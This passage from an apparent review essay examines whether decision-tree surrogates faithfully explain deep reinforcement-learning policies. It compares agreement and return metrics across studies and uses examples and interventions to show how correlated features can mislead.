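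Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, argues that the conflict is worse for policies. A policy has no list of correct actions to compare with, so return takes the place of accuracy, and very different policies can earn the same return. Researchers also have to choose the states on which to measure fidelity. Bewley thinks a tree meant to explain its teacher should not outperform it, since the tree may then hide the teacher's weaknesses. He also thinks such a tree is a tool for analysis and should not be run as a controller.

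Bewley's main complaint is that researchers train surrogates for one goal and test them for another. Coppens and colleagues trained soft trees to match the actions of a Mario-playing network, but judged them by reward. The trees' reward levelled off about 30% below the network's, and going from depth 6 to depth 7 doubled the tree's size without increasing its reward. Bewley finds the same problem in his own driving experiments. Medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest ones, although the largest matched more than 99.9% of held-out actions.

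He also questions whether Bastani and colleagues could learn about a network by analysing a VIPER tree, because the tree trains partly on states that the network may never visit. This is a good objection to using VIPER trees as explanations, but it applies less to the original paper, which mainly proposed using the tree as the controller.

However, Bewley goes too far in dismissing return as a test of an explanation. Running the tree can expose a bad explanation, because a large gap in return shows that the tree and teacher behave differently, as with the traffic-light trees. An equal return is only very weak evidence that the explanation is good, as with the toy Pong tree.

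The choice between fidelity and return also matters less for a tree that does poorly on both. Such a tree may disagree with a good teacher mostly because it makes mistakes, and correcting them improves both measures. The choice becomes unavoidable when the teacher acts badly, or when the tree has too few tests to both match the teacher and earn a high return.

### Rewarding agreement

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to improve both at once. They argue that methods such as VIPER favour reward and leave fidelity to chance. Their method gives a tree the score

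U − η · (π(a | s) − π̂(a | s))²

where U is the discounted return, the two probabilities are those that teacher and tree give to an action, and η sets how much agreement counts. EXPLAIN, the 2025 method for stored episodes, has a similar penalty.

Training uses a loop like DAgger's, in which both the teacher and the tree choose actions. After each round, the method fits a new tree and keeps it if it scores better than the old one. It stores up to ten trees in a ranked list, moves a tree up when it beats the one above it in a short test, and drops the weakest when the list is full. The agreement term therefore affects which trees are kept, but not how the tree learner chooses splits.

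The tests used three small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II: three marines against three, eight against eight, and two weak units against one strong enemy. The table covers the two marine battles. The researchers also tried a nearest-neighbours surrogate, which copies the teacher's action in the most similar recorded states, and a support vector machine, a standard classifier.

| Surrogate | Wins, 3 marines | Agreement, 3 marines | Wins, 8 marines | Agreement, 8 marines |
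|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, DAgger | 77.2% | 71.7% | 22.8% | 76.7% |
| Tree, VIPER | 77.8% | 66.0% | 0.7% | 76.5% |
| Tree, new method | 87.7% | 89.3% | 24.0% | 79.1% |
| Nearest neighbours, new method | 94.4% | 92.3% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| Support vector machine, new method | 86.2% | 90.3% | 78.8% | 76.9% |

With three marines, the new method's tree agreed with the teacher far more often than the other trees did, and it also won more. Rewarding agreement did not reduce its wins, as one would expect if the older trees were simply making mistakes when they disagreed with the teacher.

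With eight marines, agreement with the teacher barely predicted performance. All five surrogates agreed with the teacher 76% to 80% of the time, but their win rates ranged from under 1% to almost 79%. The tree with the highest agreement won fewer than a quarter of its battles. The researchers attribute VIPER's failure to its resampling, which discards many states that matter in a complicated battle.

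Liu, Chen and Tan also rank the methods by the average of agreement and scaled reward, a kind of compromise Bewley had warned against three years earlier. A surrogate can raise its average by playing better while describing the teacher less accurately, so agreement alone is the better measure for anyone who wants an explanation.

### Measuring several things at once

*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports value error, agreement, return and number of parameters separately for each surrogate, so that readers can weigh them against each other. The researchers fitted ordinary and soft trees, with depths from 2 to 9, to approximate DQNs.

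On Mountain Car, they measured value error from 400 starting points spread over every position and velocity, and agreement on a finer grid of 10,000 points. For ordinary trees, agreement rose steadily with depth, and trees of depth 7 or more matched or slightly beat the network's return of −154. Value error rose only slightly with depth. The researchers concluded that agreement predicted return better than value error did. The linear model trees for Mountain Car had also shown that a closer match in values can go with worse play.

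This conclusion rests on one network and one task, and both grids give states the network never visits as much weight as those it visits constantly. The value error can also exaggerate differences between surrogates, because it divides by each surrogate's own largest value. A cart-pole tree that always fails after 10 steps would have an error of 190/10, or 19, while one that always fails after 100 steps would have an error of 100/100, or 1. The first tree's error is 19 times as large, although its shortfall in return is only about twice as large.

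Readability needs its own measure because parameter counts can mislead. The best soft tree for Mountain Car had 190 parameters, compared with 330 for an ordinary tree of depth 7 and 1,419 for the network. But each parameter of the ordinary tree belongs to a simple test of one feature, so a person may find the larger tree easier to follow.

The framework's third task was a racing game that the network played from 96 × 96 pixel images. For each single track, ordinary trees of depth 16 or more matched almost all of the network's held-out actions and drove as well as the network. But the test was probably too easy to show that a tree that splits on pixels is an excellent surrogate. The training data for each track came from ten episodes that all started at the same point, and the researchers held out a random tenth of the frames. Ten laps by the same network can be nearly identical, and if these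 were, most held-out frames had near-copies in the training data. Holding out whole laps from new starting points would have been a better test.

### Two studies of Atari agents

Two recent studies of Atari agents report both agreement and return, and their results often conflict. Both studies build on SILVER, a 2025 method that starts from Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its share of the credit for an output. It equals the change in the expected output when that feature is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

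Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended the method from two actions to many. Their agents played MsPacman, which has nine actions, and RoadRunner, which has 18. The method works as follows:

1. The agent plays 1,000 episodes. A neural network reduces the images to 16 numbers, and the researchers calculate the Shapley value of each number in each state.
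2. A clustering algorithm sorts the states by their Shapley values into as many groups as there are actions.
3. For each pair of groups, the method finds a state about equally far from both centres, which should lie near a boundary between two actions.
4. The agent labels each of these boundary states with the action it would take, and the researchers fit a tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to the labels.

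The researchers recorded 1,000 episodes but trained each surrogate on only one labelled state per pair of actions, which is 36 states for nine actions and 153 for 18.

The trees usually scored best, and the MsPacman tree for a PPO agent slightly outscored its teacher. But higher agreement with the teacher did not always mean a higher return. A logistic regression for the same PPO agent chose the teacher's action 82.9% of the time but played badly, while a tree for a RoadRunner DQN agreed with its teacher only 54.7% of the time but outscored it.

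Errors in a few critical states could explain the first result. The second has at least two possible explanations. The tree may have found a different and better policy, or many of its disagreements may have been harmless. Atari games often have separate actions for moving left and for moving left while firing. When firing does nothing, these actions have the same effect, but choosing one instead of the other still counts as a disagreement. The researchers could distinguish between these explanations by running the tree's action and the original policy's action from the same state and counting only the disagreements that change what happens next.

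*ReShap*, by Qian, Guo and Zhao, dropped the boundary points and fitted the surrogates to every state the agent visited. It also added LunarLander, whose eight features have physical meanings. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of its teacher's. It leaves out the A2C agents on the two Atari games, which always took the same action.

| Game and teacher | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
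|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

Linear regression fails because it predicts the action's number and rounds it. A surrogate that averages actions 4 and 8 outputs action 6, which may be unrelated to either because the numbers are only labels.

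For the LunarLander DQN, the tree agreed with the teacher in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression in 73.0%, but the logistic regression earned more than four times the tree's return. The researchers respond by treating return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. For an explanation, fidelity should come first. The logistic regression earns almost twice its teacher's return, so it can't be a good account of what the teacher does. The tree is closer, but it still disagrees with the teacher in more than a fifth of states.

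*ReShap* reports fidelity scores for the full trees, but it prints the trees cut down to depth three to make them readable. A reader therefore doesn't know how often a printed tree agrees with the agent.

Both studies also tested people. The first had 30 participants, all with training in reinforcement learning, and the second had 50. Participants saw four MsPacman states and a decision tree, worked out which action the tree would choose, and rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree, so a participant could get full marks with a tree that misdescribes the agent. The trust ratings don't measure the tree's faithfulness to the agent either. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) note in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain through a Surrogate Model* that even inaccurate explanations have increased users' trust in earlier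 studies.

The questions in the second study also don't match its new tree. They give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which fit the tests in Qian and Zhao's earlier tree, whereas the new tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. The study's human results therefore seem to concern the earlier tree. A better experiment would ask participants to predict the agent's own next action, as the rescue-game study did.

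### Correlated features

*ReShap* also uses a language model to put a tree's decisions into words. One of its explanations is that the MsPacman agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and two other features were below theirs. The agent took that action in 99.7% of the 76,141 recorded states in the corresponding leaf. This is good evidence that the leaf predicts the agent's action, but not that those feature values caused it.

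For example, a hypothetical driving network brakes whenever the car ahead is less than 20 metres away and ignores that car's brake lights. In the 10,000 recorded states, the lights are on exactly when the gap is under 20 metres. A test on the gap and a test on the lights both separate the network's actions perfectly, so CART scores them equally. Suppose it picks the lights.

| Gap to the car ahead | Brake lights | Recorded states | Network | Tree |
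|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | On | 2,000 | brakes | brakes |
| Long | Off | 8,000 | drives on | drives on |
| Short | Off | 0 | brakes | drives on |
| Long | On | 0 | drives on | brakes |

Agreement is 100% on the recorded states. In the same traffic, the tree follows the same path, so agreement is also 100% on the states it visits. Cost-weighted agreement is perfect too, and the value error and the difference in return are zero. More data from the same traffic wouldn't help.

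The tree is nevertheless wrong about the network, since it implies that the network would hit a parked car whose lights are off. If the network instead used the lights and the tree tested the gap, the reader would wrongly believe that the network could avoid the parked car.

A researcher can find out which feature the network uses by changing one and leaving the other alone. When the researcher takes a recorded state with a short gap and switches the lights off in the network's input, the network still brakes, so its action in that state doesn't depend on the lights. When the researcher instead lengthens the gap and leaves the lights on, the network stops braking, so its action does depend on the gap.

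Permutation does the same thing on a larger scale. The researcher shuffles one feature's values among the recorded states and counts how often the action changes. Since 20% of states have the lights on, shuffling the lights changes their value in about 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of states. The results for network and tree are exact opposites:

| Shuffled feature | Network's actions that change | Tree's actions that change |
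|---|---|---|
| Brake lights | 0% | 32% |
| Gap | 32% | 0% |

Gross used two methods on the sepsis network. The first, permutation, needs only the network's outputs. The second sets all the weights leaving one input to zero, so it needs access to the weights.

### When changed inputs are impossible

Changing one feature alone can produce a state that could never occur, such as a lander touching the ground at a height of 50 metres. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) argues that a policy's response to such a state can't be interpreted. It therefore favours Shapley values that fill in unknown features with values that occur together with the known ones.

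This keeps the states realistic but can't separate the effects of correlated features. In the driving example, the network brakes in 20% of states. In a state with a short gap and the lights on, revealing the lights first raises the expected chance of braking from 20% to 100%, because in the data the lights are on only when the gap is short. Revealing the gap afterwards adds nothing. In the other order, revealing the gap accounts for the whole increase. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 40 percentage points, although the network ignores the lights. SILVER and *ReShap* both use this kind of Shapley value, so their feature rankings can't show which of two correlated features an agent uses.

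With a simulator, a researcher can avoid both problems by creating a realistic situation that separates the features. For example, a car parked on the road gives a short gap with the lights off, while every other input stays consistent.

Few studies run such tests on the teacher of a policy surrogate. Bastani and colleagues confirmed in 2017 that a cart-pole controller used the cart's position, and RAMi's developers changed objects in Flappy Bird images. Sieusahai and Guzdial described Atari screens by the position and velocity of each patch of colour, such as the ball and paddle in Breakout, and fitted trees to deep agents. The trees matched 87% to 94% of the agents' actions on Atlantis, Gopher, Breakout and Star Gunner. Permuting the features that a tree relied on changed the agent's behaviour.

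This is evidence that the trees' features affect the agents' decisions, and the lights-based driving tree would have failed the same test. But the test can't detect features that the agent uses and the tree leaves out. To find those, researchers also need to permute the features missing from the tree.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) applies a similar procedure to logical rules that approximate a policy, measuring how much a permutation changes how often the rules apply. This shows what the rules depend on, but the network could depend on something else.

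Researchers can also add changed inputs to the training data. In the driving example, they could add 1,000 network-labelled states for each of the two missing combinations. The gap test would still be right in all 12,000 states, while the lights test would be wrong in 2,000, so CART would choose the gap test. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023) tried this approach on simulations of many interacting individuals. Surrogates trained on interventions predicted the effects of interventions better and fit ordinary runs only slightly worse. A small tree might lose more accuracy on ordinary runs, because it has few tests and may use some of them on states that rarely occur.

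Surrogates other than trees can also match a model's outputs without matching its reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined whether open language models can stand in for closed ones and found that similar predictions did not guarantee that the same parts of the input mattered to both models. It recommends checking a surrogate at the level at which people will use it. For a tree, that means using an agreement score to support claims about what the network does and an intervention to support claims about why.

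### Explaining a network or replacing it

Because a surrogate's faithfulness is hard to establish, it may be better to use a readable model directly. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for doing this in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque models. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. Any other explanation would be wrong in some cases, and a user who saw only the explanation wouldn't know which. She also argued that, contrary to common belief, readable models are not necessarily less accurate, especially when the data has meaningful features.

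Rudin's argument works well for cart-pole, where a three-node tree earns the maximum return, so there is little reason to deploy the network and use the tree only to explain it. Extracting a tree from a network can even serve her purpose. Bewley cites her when he describes the network as a stepping stone that researchers can discard once the tree performs well enough.

One reply is that a good readable policy may not exist. None of the small policies in the study by Kohler and colleagues solved Seaquest, and a tree for the simulated running robot needed thousands of nodes. A defender of Rudin could answer that playing Seaquest does not involve high-stakes decisions, and that the sensors in a hospital or a power plant usually have names. Settling the disagreement for a given task requires knowing whether anyone has seriously tried to train a readable policy, and how much performance that policy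 loses.

Another reply is that some people cannot choose which model to explain. An accident investigator has to explain the network that was in control, so a new tree would be irrelevant even if it performed very well.

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without always being right. Bewley describes a surrogate as a scientific instrument for examining the network. Researchers found a fault in their data because the hockey tree split repeatedly on the duration of events. The tree only had to make them suspect the fault, since they could check for it elsewhere.

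This reply is weaker when someone needs an explanation of one particular decision. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, interviewed ten people who regularly used explanation tools for reinforcement learning. One had distilled a network into decision trees for a game. The trees' explanations were obvious for simple actions (a unit attacked because it saw an enemy) and plainly wrong for sophisticated ones. We can't tell from one user's experience how common the problem is, but a small tree is likely to fail this way because it has too few tests for unusual situations.

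Wu and colleagues then built a tool that does not use a surrogate. It estimates how the network's decision would change if the agent had not observed a given object, and it lets users edit what the agent observed and see how its behaviour changes. In a study with 14 participants, developers found 20.9% more abnormal behaviours and limitations with this tool than with the baseline method. One can therefore reject Rudin's advice to abandon opaque models and still agree with her that surrogates explain them poorly.

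An unfaithful explanation also matters less when the user can test it before acting. A developer who suspects that a driving network ignores parked cars can put one in the simulator. A doctor who reads that a network recommends a drug because of low blood pressure can change the blood pressure in the input and see whether the recommendation changes, if the hospital's software allows it. If the software shows only the tree's reason, the doctor cannot tell whether that reason is wrong for this patient.
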